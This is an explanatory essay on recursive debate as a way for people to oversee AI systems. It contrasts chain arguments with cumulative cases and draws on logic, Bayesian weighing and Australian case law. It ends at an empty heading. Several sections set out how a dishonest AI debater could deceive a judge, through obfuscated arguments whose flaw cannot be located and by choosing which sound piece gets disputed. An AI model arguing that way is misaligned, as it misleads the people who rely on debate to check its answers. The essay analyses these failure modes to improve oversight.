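# Recursive AI debate about conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence

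## How does recursive debate work, and why does it narrow to one step?

Recursive debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, usually a person, who knows less than either of them. In each round, one system breaks its claim into smaller claims (subclaims), and the other picks one to dispute. The debate then continues only about that subclaim. After enough rounds, the disputed subclaim is simple enough for the judge to look up or work out, and whichever system is right about it wins the whole debate.

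Such a method is needed because much of AI training rewards answers that people rate highly, which works only as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the OpenAI paper that introduced the idea, starts from tasks a person can demonstrate, such as picking up a block. A person can't demonstrate some harder tasks, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can still recognise success. On still harder tasks, answers can have flaws too subtle for the person to notice. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues), an account of OpenAI's debate research in the second half of 2019, compares this to a layperson paying a physicist according to how good the answers look, which rewards lazy and incorrect physics. Researchers call the search for a better method scalable oversight.

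### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues proposed having a second, equally capable system look for the flaws. Both systems see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The debates are used to train the systems, so that afterward a user needs only the opening answer. The scheme depends on the conjecture that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper leaves to experiment.

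The first example in "AI safety via debate" is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. A judge who stopped there would side with Bob, because Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind. Neither debater discusses the beaches, the time of year or the merits of Hawaii. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. Fully trained debaters are expected to open with their best answer, though this rule would be harsh for people who are trying to learn from each other.

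A debate therefore follows one path through a tree of possible arguments. The full justification for an answer may require the whole tree, which is too large for anyone to read. A single path is evidence about the tree only because two strong opponents chose it, each aiming for the weakest point in the other's argument. Irving and colleagues compare this to the game of Go, where an amateur cannot evaluate a professional's moves but can count the score at the end.

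### A round under the 2019 rules

Debaters in the original game could say what they liked. When Barnes and colleagues had people debate physics puzzles in free text, the dishonest debater often ignored questions, or pretended not to understand them, and drew attention away from the weak part of the argument. The team responded by building the narrowing into the rules. At the end of 2019 a round went like this:

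1. Both debaters, at the same time, support their positions with two to four claims each. Position and support together must fit into 250 characters.
2. Each debater raises objections, either to particular claims of the opponent or to the way those claims fit together.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections received. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument. To challenge one is to accept that the debate may turn on it.
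4. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round, and everything else drops out.

The winner of the new round wins the game. Since each new round may lead to another, the last round decides the whole debate. The debate stops at a preset depth, or earlier if no challenged objection remains. The judge then rules on the final claim and objection, using the earlier rounds only for context. The team had not settled who should choose the objection in step 4, so to be conservative they let the dishonest debater choose. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time with at most ten minutes per debate.

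In their worked example, two debaters disagree about how many primes there are up to 20. There are eight, but the dishonest debater says nine. To reach nine, the dishonest debater must overcount in at least one half of the range, and chooses the lower half, claiming five primes up to 10 where the honest debater counts four. In the next round, they disagree about the numbers from 6 to 10, where the dishonest debater claims two primes and the honest debater one. The judge can settle this by checking five numbers.

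A dishonest debater can still exploit the ambiguity of the word "between". The rules allow a debater to question an earlier copy of the opponent that has not seen the rest of the debate, so the honest debater asks such a copy to define the word in symbols. The copy answers "greater than 5 and at most 10", which makes the claim of two primes false. If the range had included 5, the claim would have been true, but the two parts of the count would have overlapped, and the honest debater could have challenged the addition.

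### What the judge saves

If each claim splits into q subclaims and the debate runs for d rounds, the argument written out in full ends in q^d statements that somebody has to check. With four subclaims per claim and ten rounds, that is 4^10, or 1,048,576 statements. The judge sees at most forty subclaims and rules on one.

Irving and colleagues use the same halving method to count all the primes up to n binary digits. Alice states the total for the whole range and for its lower half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob points to that half. After n rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. With n = 100, the range contains about 10^30 numbers and the debate takes a hundred rounds. Irving and colleagues also prove a general version. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge with modest power can settle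 any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes. They treat this as an analogy and do not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how little the judge has to read when the debate is about a computation made of s elementary logical steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer and three values from Alice's record, a total of log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. This proof also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

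Alice still has to write out all million steps in that version. Recursion saves the debaters work as well, because they spell out only the parts that are disputed. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a review of a large software change. The reviewing system says that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coding system traces through the function, and the reviewer disputes a single call to a software library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the live system runs a different version. A person can check the version number without reading the code.

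Some last steps will be harder to check than a version number. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen, where Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Because she has said it is the first, she can't retreat to earlier lemmas when challenged. But the final inference may still contain terms the judge does not know, and Irving and colleagues leave open whether people can reliably check the logic of sentences they only half understand.

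### Why one false step is enough

All of this assumes that the main claim is true only if every subclaim is. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) use the word "aggregator" for the rule that turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the main claim. In classic debate the aggregator is a logical AND, so the conclusion loses its support if any subclaim is false.

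The old schoolroom proof that 2 = 1 shows the effect. Let a and b both stand for the number 1.

1. a = b
2. a² = ab
3. a² − b² = ab − b²
4. (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b)
5. a + b = b
6. 2b = b, so 2 = 1

Alice defends the proof with two subclaims, that line 4 follows from line 1 and that line 6 follows from line 4. The first is true, so Bob disputes the second. Alice splits it into two more subclaims, that line 5 follows from line 4 by dividing both sides by a − b, and that line 6 follows from line 5 because a = b. Bob disputes the division. The judge sees that a − b is zero, so the division is invalid and Alice loses. The debate never examines lines 2 and 3, and doing so wouldn't change the result, because the step to line 5 would be invalid even if they were correct.

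People often give bad proofs of true theorems, so a flaw in Alice's argument doesn't show that her conclusion is false. To conclude that her answer is wrong because she lost one step, the judge must also assume that if the answer were right, Alice would have had a flawless argument for it and would have used it. This assumption is the reason for the harsh rule about Hawaii.

Researchers want a debate protocol to be complete, meaning that an honest debater with a correct claim can win whatever the opponent does, and sound, meaning that an honest opponent can defeat a false claim whatever its defender does. Both look easy to achieve for a chain. If the claim is true, Alice offers only true subclaims, so whichever one Bob picks, the judge ends up with a true statement. If the claim is false, at least one subclaim must be false. Bob picks that one, Alice has to defend it with further subclaims,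 at least one of which is again false, and they continue until they reach a falsehood the judge can see. This reasoning fails for a cumulative case, where the conclusion rests on many pieces of evidence and needs none of them in particular, because a false piece no longer implies a false conclusion. Even for chains, the reasoning has a gap, because Bob has to know which subclaim is false.

### Obfuscated arguments

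A debater of unlimited power always knows where an argument goes wrong, but real systems and people may not. Elizabeth Barnes found this when she played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She was confident that without friction they must squirt equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she argued that one pipe squirts farther because of Bernoulli's principle, by which faster-flowing water has lower pressure. As the honest debater, she was pretty sure that this argument was wrong but could not say where.

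Barnes and Christiano named the problem in *Debate update* in 2020. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know there is a mistake but neither can find it. The standard example comes from cryptography. Take a very large number N that is the product of two secret primes. Fast tests can show that N is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater, Alice, nevertheless claims that N is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into q intervals and makes one subclaim for each, that it contains no factor of N. Nearly all of these subclaims are true. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that at most two can be false, because N has only two prime factors. Her opponent, Bob, runs the fast test and knows that Alice is lying, but he has to choose an interval. If he chooses one without a factor, Alice can divide it further and tell the truth for the rest of the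 debate.

Nobody knows a quick and reliable way for Bob to pick an interval that contains a factor, rather than guess, because any such method would also be a quick way to factor the number. He could cut the range in half, pick the half that contains a factor, and repeat. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a number with 2,048 binary digits, so he would have a factor after at most 2,048 halvings. No quick method for factoring is known, and the security of RSA encryption depends on factoring being hard.

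So Bob guesses which subclaim is false. If one of the q subclaims at each level is false, he picks it with probability 1/q each round and reaches the false statement after d rounds with probability 1/q^d. With four subclaims and ten rounds, that is about one chance in a million. He would need about a million debates to expect to catch Alice once, which is as much work as checking the whole tree.

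The trick also works without number theory. Barnes and Christiano suggest that a debater defending a false claim F could choose a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then assert both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The debater can defend each assertion in the same way, using a new statement that is about as likely to be true as false. After d rounds there are 2^d final statements, of which one is false, and nothing shows which.

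The researchers did not think the factoring example would fool a real judge, because an honest debater could probably explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for primality, so failing to find one proves little. They were worried about the physics puzzles because, as far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every puzzle they had studied. The honest arguments were also long and fragile, and one had more than twenty statements before most of its branches reached anything checkable. This is one team's experience with one kind of question, so it is weak evidence about how often trained AI systems would argue this way, but it shows how difficult the judge's position can be. Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge faces a long chain in which nearly every inspected step is fine, with one debater saying that a mistake is unlikely and the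 other saying that there is probably one somewhere. A judge who rejects all such arguments gives up completeness, because honest debaters with long correct proofs will lose, but a judge who accepts them all gives up soundness.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the dilemma by dropping recursion. Alice writes out the entire argument in steps that a human could judge, and an honest Bob with ordinary computing power can go through it and find any error. With RSA-2048, she would have to write down a check of every candidate factor, which no machine can do, so she can't present the false argument. But some honest arguments are also too long to write out. An AI system may reach an answer through shortcuts it learned in training, and reaching the same answer in steps a human could judge could take more computing power than any system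 has. Later protocols bring recursion back and have Bob choose subclaims at random or state probabilities for them.

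## How does a cumulative case differ from a chain of steps?

Suppose people in a town fall ill, and a judge has to decide whether a factory's discharge caused the illness. An investigator could argue in a chain of steps: the factory used a certain solvent, the solvent got into the drains, the drains empty into the river, the town drinks from the river, and so on until people get sick. If the drains actually empty into a sealed tank, the argument fails, however good the other steps are. The investigator could also build a cumulative case from many observations. The illness is more common among people who drink river water, it eased while the factory was closed for a strike, and a dozen other observations are what we would expect if the factory were to blame. If the records from the strike turn out to be worthless, the other observations still count.

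In a chain of steps, the conclusion loses its support if any one step is false, whereas a cumulative case is a collection of observations that can lose any one of them and still support its conclusion.

In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), the American philosopher Charles Peirce complained that Descartes had replaced the many arguments of medieval philosophy with a single thread of inference. He thought philosophers should copy the successful sciences and rely more on having many different arguments than on the conclusiveness of any one. He wanted their reasoning to be like a cable, whose fibres can be very thin "provided they are sufficiently numerous and intimately connected", rather than a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link.

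### Taking one premise away

Logic textbooks make a similar distinction between "linked" premises, which support a conclusion only in combination, and "convergent" ones, which support it separately. Stephen Thomas introduced the pair in a 1977 textbook. David Hitchcock, in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2014), gives an example of each. The linked argument is that there is no life on Mars, because the planet's atmosphere is in a stable equilibrium and life would have made it unstable. Neither premise supports the conclusion without the other. The convergent argument is that states should abolish the death penalty because it violates human rights codes, can't be reversed when the convict was innocent, deters no better than a long prison term, and isn't needed to stop the convict from killing again. A reader who rejects the claim about deterrence still has three reasons left.

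This suggests testing an argument by removing one premise and seeing how much support is left. According to Trudy Govier, who wrote a widely used textbook on argument, removing some convergent premises leaves the rest as relevant as before.

Yu and Zenker (2022), in *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures*, list five conflicting versions of the test that Douglas Walton collected. The versions differ on whether to suppose that a premise is false or only that nobody knows whether it is true. They also differ on whether the conclusion must then lose all its support or just enough that the rest no longer suffices. Thomas's own test counts a man's wet swimming suit and plastered-down hair as linked evidence that he has been swimming, because losing either one weakens the conclusion, though most people would call them separate signs. By that standard, nearly every cumulative case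 would be a chain. The version that fits the definition of a chain is the strictest one, in which we suppose that a premise is false and check whether the others still give any support.

Even this version can mislead. Hitchcock adds a false third premise to the Mars argument, that Mars is an asteroid. The argument is as good as before because it never needed that premise. So refuting one premise of a linked argument doesn't always refute the argument, and Hitchcock writes that "we need to check and see" whether it does. Yu and Zenker object more generally that logicians are supposed to work out an argument's structure first and then use it to judge the argument's strength. But nobody can run the removal test without already judging how strong the remaining premises are.

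I think of this as mostly a problem for textbooks, but it matters for debate too.

A judge who sees only one disputed premise can't tell whether the argument needs it. The judge also has to know, at least roughly, what the other premises contribute.

### Reasons that people weigh

Much everyday cumulative reasoning is what the philosopher Carl Wellman in 1971 called "conduction", which he set beside deduction and induction. *Conductive Argument*, an encyclopedia entry from the French research laboratory ICAR, lists his examples. In one, a book is good because it is interesting and thought-provoking. In another, a man is morally good, despite being tactless and nonconformist, because of his underlying kindness and real integrity. Wellman required the conclusion to be about an individual case, and the premises to support it without settling it. Govier dropped the restriction to individual cases.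 In her version, each premise bears on the conclusion separately and inconclusively, and the arguer may admit that some considerations count against it.

The factory observations fit Govier's wording but not the narrower definition in *Appeals to Considerations* (Hitchcock, 2013), where the conclusion of a conductive argument has to be a status that depends on the features cited. For example, a clean beach is part of what makes a resort hotel worth going back to. By contrast, two women can have the same symptoms of pregnancy although only one of them is pregnant, and a test can settle which. Hitchcock calls reasoning from symptoms to their cause an argument from sign, and the factory case is one of these.

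In the hotel example, it is hard to say what a number for the strength of each reason would mean, and Govier says that we can't literally measure that strength. In the factory example, the factory either made people ill or it didn't, whatever anyone has observed. We can therefore ask how probable each observation would be if it did and if it didn't, and so give the observation a weight.

Hitchcock also found conductive reasoning in 28% of 50 arguments sampled from books in a university library, and in 49% of 37 arguments sampled from callers to radio talk shows. These figures are only a rough guide to how common cumulative cases are, because the samples were small and the counts leave out arguments from sign.

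### Twelve observations about a factory

Odds are the ratio of the probability that a claim is true to the probability that it is false. Odds of 1 to 100 mean a probability of about 1%, and odds of 4 to 1 mean 80%. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the chance of finding more illness among river drinkers is 60% if the factory is to blame and 30% if it isn't. That finding has a likelihood ratio of 2.

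By Bayes' theorem, the odds after seeing a piece of evidence are the odds before it (the prior odds) times its likelihood ratio. With several independent pieces, one multiplies by each ratio in turn:

odds after the evidence = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Observations are independent if, once we know whether the factory did it, learning one doesn't help us predict the others. When the evidence overlaps, this condition fails and multiplying overstates the case.

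Suppose the judge starts with odds of 1 to 100 that the factory made the town ill, and the investigator has twelve independent observations, each twice as likely if the factory caused the illness as if it didn't. The first observation raises the odds to 2 to 100, or about 2%, which is too low to blame the factory. But all twelve together multiply the original odds by 4,096, raising them to about 41 to 1.

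Now suppose some of the observations are unsound, meaning they support neither side when examined. An unsound observation has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it no longer doubles the odds.

| Sound observations | Odds that the factory did it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 41 to 1 | 98% |
| 11 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 9 | 5 to 1 | 84% |
| 7 | 1.3 to 1 | 56% |
| 6 | 0.64 to 1 | 39% |
| 0 | 0.01 to 1 | 1% |

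Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which is closer to what people mean by weighing evidence. In base 2, the logarithm of the prior odds is about −6.6, and each sound observation adds 1. Zero corresponds to even odds, so at least seven sound observations are needed to make the conclusion more likely than not.

The margin is the number of pieces of evidence that would have to fail before the conclusion changed. It depends on the standard of proof as well as on the evidence. If the judge only has to decide whether the factory is more likely to blame than not, six of the twelve observations would have to fail. If the judge requires a probability of 95%, two failures are enough, because the ten remaining observations give only 91%.

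A cumulative case can also have no support to spare. When exactly seven observations are sound, losing any one of them takes the odds below even, so all seven are necessary for that verdict. Walton's versions of the removal test give different results here. On one version, the argument looks linked because the remaining six observations no longer give sufficient support. On another, it does not, because the six still give a lot of support, raising the probability from the judge's initial 1% to 39%, whereas a chain with a broken step would give none.

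A piece of evidence can also turn out to count against the conclusion. A closer look might show that river drinkers were healthier than their neighbours. That observation might be twice as probable if the factory was innocent, which would give it a likelihood ratio of 1/2. With the other eleven observations sound, the odds would fall to about 10 to 1, compared with 20 to 1 if this one were merely unsound.

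Theorists disagree about whether separate arguments for a conclusion add up, and *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* describes two views. John Pollock held that a conclusion supported by several separate arguments is only as well justified as the strongest of them makes it. Marcin Selinger's formula combines their support, so two independent arguments that each give a claim an acceptability of 3/4 together give it 7/8.

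The obvious counterexample to Pollock's view is that two independent witnesses are more convincing than one. Pollock replied that their reports are premises of a single argument. He could treat the twelve observations the same way, so his view doesn't rule out the factory calculation. The multiplication follows from probability theory, given independence and the likelihood ratios.

### The same conclusion from a chain

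A chain of twelve steps, from the solvent in the factory's store to the symptoms in the town, could reach the same conclusion. Suppose each step has a 95% chance of being true, given the steps before it. The chance that all twelve are true is then 0.95^12, or about 54%. To match the 98% that the twelve observations gave, each step would need a probability of about 99.8%. Unlike a cumulative case, which gets stronger with each sound observation, a chain gets weaker with each uncertain step.

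If one step in the chain is false, the eleven true ones don't help. Once the judge learns that the drains empty into a sealed tank, this argument gives no reason to blame the factory, and the odds go back to 1 to 100. They fall further if the drains were the only way for the solvent to reach the river. In the cumulative case, the twelve observations still give a 95% probability that the factory is to blame, even when one of them is unsound.

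Walton thought the linked-convergent distinction was mainly useful for showing what a critic has to do. According to ICAR's *Linked Argumentation*, he held that a critic can refute a linked argument by showing that one premise is false, but has to test each converging argument separately. In a recursive debate, a defender loses by conceding one step of a chain, but the investigator with twelve converging observations can concede one and still very probably be right.

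### Can the cumulative case become a deduction?

Deductivists hold that in a good argument the premises guarantee the conclusion. When the premises of an everyday argument don't, deductivists say the speaker has left a premise unstated. Peirce gave an early form of this idea in his 1868 essay. He argued that if an inference relies on an unstated fact, that fact could be added as a premise, so every valid incomplete argument is "virtually complete". The deductivist Leo Groarke gives the example "Jones is a politician, so he is not to be trusted", and supplies the premise that no politicians can be trusted. Shecaira (2018) doubts that the argument contains that specific premise.

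Govier objects that the missing premise is often one nobody should accept. She discusses whether a university should block students from viewing violent pornography on its computers. The fact that blocking is censorship settles the question only if all censorship is wrong. If the premise is instead that censorship is wrong other things being equal, the reasons for blocking become relevant again.

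In the factory case a deductivist can supply a much better premise:

1. At least seven of the twelve observations are sound.
2. If at least seven of the twelve are sound, the factory probably made the town ill.
3. Therefore the factory probably made the town ill.

The conclusion follows necessarily, and line 2 comes straight from the table. Lines 1 and 2 are linked, because neither supports the conclusion without the other. So the deductivist is right that a cumulative case can take a deductive form.

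However, if an opponent refutes one observation, eleven remain, so line 1 is still true and the conclusion still follows. Any seven of the twelve observations are enough, and there are 792 ways to choose them. The opponent has to refute six observations to make line 1 false. The investigator could get a real chain by naming seven particular observations and discarding the other five, but then one refutation would break the argument, and a 98% case would become a 56% one.

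Yu and Zenker's example of the swimmer shows the same thing on a small scale. If we add the premise that a wet swimming suit implies swimming, that premise and the wet suit become a linked pair, even though we have learned nothing new about the man.

Line 2, which serves as an aggregator, also needs its own defence. It assumes prior odds of 1 to 100 and likelihood ratios of 2. If the prior odds are instead 1 to 1,000, seven sound observations give a probability of only 11%. If only the likelihood ratios change, to 1.5, seven observations give 15% and all twelve give barely more than even odds. An opponent can therefore defeat the deductive version without disputing any observation, and the deductivist's rewriting makes this weakness easy to see.

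It also assumes that no other evidence bears on the question. Peirce's example is a cholera patient who collapsed, was bled copiously, and was up and about the next morning. That is fair evidence that bleeding helps, until we learn that the doctor knew of a hundred other trials and concealed the results. Every premise about the patient is still true, but together they no longer give us good reason to think bleeding helps. In the factory case, a thirteenth observation that is twice as probable if the factory is innocent would take seven sound observations from 1.3 to 1 down to 0.64 to 1. Line 2 needs an extra clause stating that no such observation exists, which the twelve observations can't establish.

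Some theorists of conductive argument add a premise, much like line 2, that the reasons for the conclusion outweigh the reasons against it. Allen discusses a paper in which Yun Xie argues that this premise applies only in some cases. David Godden, in *Deductivism as an interpretative strategy* (2005), objects to recasting arguments as deductions unless the arguer is aiming at the deductive standard, or ought to be. An investigator who gathers twelve weak signs is usually aiming at a lower standard.

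### Real arguments mix the two

Most cumulative cases contain chains. Beardsley, whose 1950 textbook was Thomas's source for the word "convergent", recognised that one converging reason may consist of several premises that need each other. Suppose one of the twelve observations is that a well near the factory contains the solvent. That observation depends on somebody having sampled the right well, used a clean bottle and calibrated the instrument. If the bottle was dirty, the observation is unsound, and the case loses one doubling and goes from 98% to 95%.

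A step in a chain can also rest on a cumulative case. To win damages, the townspeople might have to show that the factory released the solvent, that the solvent made them ill, and that the owners were careless. Their claim fails if any of these is false. But their support for the second step could be the twelve observations, and an opponent who challenged that step in the next round of a debate would find no single supporting statement that has to be true.

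A cumulative case is most vulnerable to a single error when many of its observations depend on the same step. If all twelve observations come from one register of patients, they all depend on its accuracy. An opponent who shows that the register is forged takes the odds from 41 to 1 back to 1 to 100.

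## When does a dispute over one piece mislead about the whole?

Let Alice be the investigator who blames the factory and Bob her opponent. Alice asserts all twelve observations. Each is independently sound with probability 0.9, and Bob can recognise an unsound one. They debate under the usual rule that whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

Bob wins if he disputes one unsound observation and the judge agrees that it is worthless. The chance that all twelve are sound is 0.9^12, or about 28%, so Bob can win this way about 72% of the time. But the factory is probably to blame as long as at least seven observations are sound, which happens more than 99.9% of the time. Only about one in 1,300 of Alice's defeats comes in a case where six or more observations are unsound.

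### A refuted piece is not a refuted conclusion

Suppose Bob disputes the solvent in the well, and the last round shows that the sample bottle was dirty. The judge is right to discard that observation, but wrong to reject the claim about the factory because of it. That claim should require at least seven of the twelve observations to hold, whereas the last-round rule requires all twelve.

The rule also penalises Alice for gathering evidence. She loses 52% of her debates with seven observations, 72% with twelve, and 96% with thirty, although thirty sound observations would multiply the odds by about a billion. She would win more often by presenting only a few of them, but the judge would then have less evidence.

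The rules that Barnes and colleagues used in 2019 ease the problem a little by letting Alice concede an objection. If she sees that Bob is right about the bottle, she can give up that well and defend the conclusion with the other eleven. But if she honestly believes the sample is good, she will challenge the objection and lose the whole debate.

Bob can also make conceding more damaging to Alice by objecting to sound observations. Suppose one of twelve observations is unsound, and Bob objects to it and five sound ones. If Alice can't tell which objection is right, she can concede five and stay above even odds, but conceding all six would put her below. So she has to challenge one, with a one in six chance of picking the unsound one. Even if she wins, the judge is left with seven observations and a probability of 56%, although the eleven sound ones justify 95%.

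### A defended piece is not a defended conclusion

Now suppose that only three of the twelve observations are sound. The odds are 8 to 100, so the probability that the factory did it is about 7%. If Bob can't tell which observations are sound and picks one at random, it will be sound a quarter of the time. When it is, Alice defends it, the judge finds nothing wrong, and she wins the debate for a conclusion that is very probably false.

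The judge learned from the last round only that one observation's likelihood ratio of 2 is correct, and evidence of that strength is far too weak to blame the factory.

Alice may even be able to choose which observation they debate, since the 2019 rules let the dishonest debater pick which objection to pursue. If Bob is uncertain and objects to all twelve observations, a dishonest Alice who knows which three are sound can always pick one of those.

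A successful defence would be much stronger evidence if Bob could recognise any unsound observation. He would then dispute a sound one only if there were no unsound ones, so his failure would show that all twelve were sound. The original hope for debate rests on this inference. It fails for obfuscated arguments, though Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could still trust an argument "robust enough that it is correct unless it has many flaws", because random checks would then have a fair chance of finding a flaw.

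### An opponent does not pick a typical piece

Suppose Alice's file contains twelve observations. The judge knows that eleven are sound if the file is good and three if it is bad, and considers both equally likely. The probability that the factory is to blame is 95% if the file is good and 7% if it is bad. Bob disputes one observation and proves it unsound.

If the judge had picked that observation at random, finding it unsound would be nine times as likely with the bad file as with the good one, and the judge should be 90% sure that the file is bad. But Bob searched for an unsound observation, and he would have found one in either file. His success has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the judge should still be only 50% sure that the file is bad.

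The judge could tell the two files apart if Bob kept disputing observations, because he can refute only one unsound observation in the good file but nine in the bad file. A debate that ends after a single dispute doesn't show the judge this difference.

### When one piece does settle the matter

Sometimes Bob deserves to win on a single point. If all twelve observations were readings of the town's water from one faulty instrument, the fault would make them all worthless, as with the forged register of patients. If only five came from that instrument, the other seven would still make it more likely than not that the factory was to blame.

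The mere possibility of such a fault already weakens the case, before anyone proves it. Evidence law has the same problem with witnesses who may have copied each other, and Hamer, in *The Continuing Saga of the Chamberlain Direction* (1997), a study of circumstantial evidence in Australian courts, gives the standard correction. The likelihood ratio of the second piece has to take the first piece as known:

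L(E₂) = P(E₂ | H and E₁) ÷ P(E₂ | not H and E₁)

Suppose a working instrument gives a high reading 60% of the time if the factory is to blame and 30% of the time if it isn't, and the instrument has a 10% chance of being stuck on high. The first high reading then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. The second has a ratio of only about 1.35, because after one high reading, another is partly what one would expect from a stuck instrument. The combined ratio is about 2.4 after three high readings, then falls with each further one, and after twelve it is only 1.02. Even if the factory is to blame, a working instrument would give twelve high readings in a row only about twice in a thousand tries, so such a run is mostly evidence that the instrument is stuck.

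Better readings would help only up to a point. If there is a 10% chance of a fault that would have produced all the readings anyway, their combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 10, however many there are and however accurate the instrument is when it works. By comparison, twelve independent observations multiplied the odds by 4,096.

A single piece can also settle the matter if it provides most of the support for the conclusion. Suppose eleven of the observations are weak, with likelihood ratios of 1.2 each, and the twelfth is a dye in the patients' blood that hardly anyone but this factory uses, with a ratio of 500. Together they bring the odds to 37 to 1, or 97%. If Bob refutes one of the weak observations, the probability barely changes. If he shows that the laboratory mixed up the blood samples, the probability drops to 7%. Eleven observations remain in both cases, so counting them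 would not reveal the difference.

A third possibility is that the case has no margin, as when exactly seven observations are sound. How often this matters depends on how sure the judge needs to be. The table uses the earlier example of twelve observations, each of which doubles the odds if sound and has a 0.9 probability of being sound.

| Probability the judge requires | Sound observations needed | Chance that Alice has enough | Chance that all twelve are sound |
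|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 7 | 99.9% | 28% |
| 80% | 9 | 97% | 28% |
| 90% | 10 | 89% | 28% |
| 95% | 11 | 66% | 28% |
| 97% | 12 | 28% | 28% |

The last-round rule is exactly right for a judge who requires 97%. At that standard, this cumulative case has no evidence to spare, so like a chain, it fails if any one piece fails. The rule's error grows in proportion to the margin by which the evidence exceeds the judge's standard, so the rule is most wrong about the strongest cases.

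Fabrication is different again, because it casts doubt on observations that Bob hasn't challenged. Suppose 95% of investigators never invent anything, and the other 5% invent half of what they report. Before the debate, the chance that at least seven of Alice's twelve observations are sound is about 97%. If Bob proves that she made one up, the judge knows which kind of investigator she is, and each of the remaining eleven is as likely to be invented as real. The chance that at least seven of them are sound is then 27%. If Bob had found an honest mistake instead, the other eleven would have remained credible, and there would still be a 95% probability that the factory was to blame.

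So the judge needs to know why a piece failed and who else relied on the same source. If four investigators had contributed three observations each and one of them had made some up, the case would lose at most three observations, and the other nine would give 84%.

### Links and strands in court

In *Regina v Exall And Others* (1866), an English criminal trial, Chief Baron Pollock told the jury that circumstantial evidence is not a chain, because a chain would fall if any one link broke. He thought it was more like "a rope composed of several cords", where one strand might be too weak to hold the weight but three together might be strong enough. Peirce compared philosophical reasoning to a cable two years later.

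For a while, Australian courts took the opposite approach. Hamer traces the problem to a 1973 murder appeal, Van Beelen, in which the Supreme Court of South Australia held that when guilt is inferred from several facts whose existence is in doubt, "the combination counts for nothing". In 1984 most of the High Court's judges reasoned similarly in the case of Lindy Chamberlain, whom prosecutors accused of killing her baby in the family car. They held that the jury could infer guilt from facts that were individually too weak to prove it, but only if it was satisfied of each fact beyond reasonable doubt. Under that rule, the jury should not have relied on the traces of baby's blood in the car, because the defence had raised doubts about the blood tests.

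This is harsher than the last-round rule. Suppose "beyond reasonable doubt" means at least 95%, though courts avoid giving a number. A jury that was 90% sure of each of the twelve factory observations would have to ignore all of them and return to odds of 1 to 100, even though no one had refuted any of the observations.

Justice Deane's dissent in Chamberlain used two imaginary prosecutions. In the first, the case depends on each of four matters, so the jury must be sure of all four, because small doubts add up. In the second, any one of two hundred matters would establish guilt, and each is more likely true than not, so it would be absurd for the jury to discard them one by one. If each matter is 51% likely to be true and all are independent, the chance that all two hundred are false is about 1 in 10^62. That chance is so small almost entirely because the matters are assumed to be independent.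 If all two hundred came from one witness who was either truthful or lying throughout, the chance of guilt might be no better than 51%.

The High Court eventually accepted Deane's distinction in Shepherd v The Queen (1990). The Crown accused Shepherd of conspiring to import heroin and relied on two undercover police officers who said they had heard him taking instructions, several accomplices, and financial records. Justice Dawson held that the jury should consider all this evidence together. Only "indispensable links in a chain of reasoning" need proof beyond reasonable doubt, not the strands of a cable. In an earlier appeal in the same case, Justice Roden had calculated how probable a conclusion is when it rests on facts that are each 90% probable. If any one of three facts would be enough, the conclusion is 99.9% probable. If all three have to be true, the probability is just under 73%,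 and with a fourth it falls below 66%.

Hamer argues that Dawson was wrong to claim that his rule agreed with Van Beelen and the Chamberlain majority, and that the High Court caused years of confusion by not overruling them. Roden warned that juries can rarely put numbers on their degrees of belief. Hamer replies that rough numbers can still help, just as a sketch map can guide someone to the right place. They are useful here because an added piece of evidence strengthens one kind of argument and weakens the other.

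Trial judges still have to decide which kind of argument they are hearing. A LEAP Legal Software case note describes a 2016 ruling in New South Wales where Justice Bellew refused to give a "links in a chain" direction, partly because it might confuse the jury. That direction is for facts whose absence would force an acquittal. He instead told the jury to treat the evidence as strands in a cable. Another LEAP note describes a 2004 appeal with the opposite result. The court entered an acquittal, on the principle that if the case effectively collapses without one fact, the judge must tell the jury that this fact needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. Both rulings in effect apply the removal test from the logic textbooks.

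The Chamberlain majority had reason to worry, because a jury may give blood in a car enormous weight. Suppose there was a 30% chance that the tests would have indicated a baby's blood whether or not there was any. The result would then have a likelihood ratio of at most about 3.3, by the same reasoning as with the stuck instrument. A jury could give it that reduced weight instead of ignoring it or treating it as decisive.

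### "Divide and conquer"

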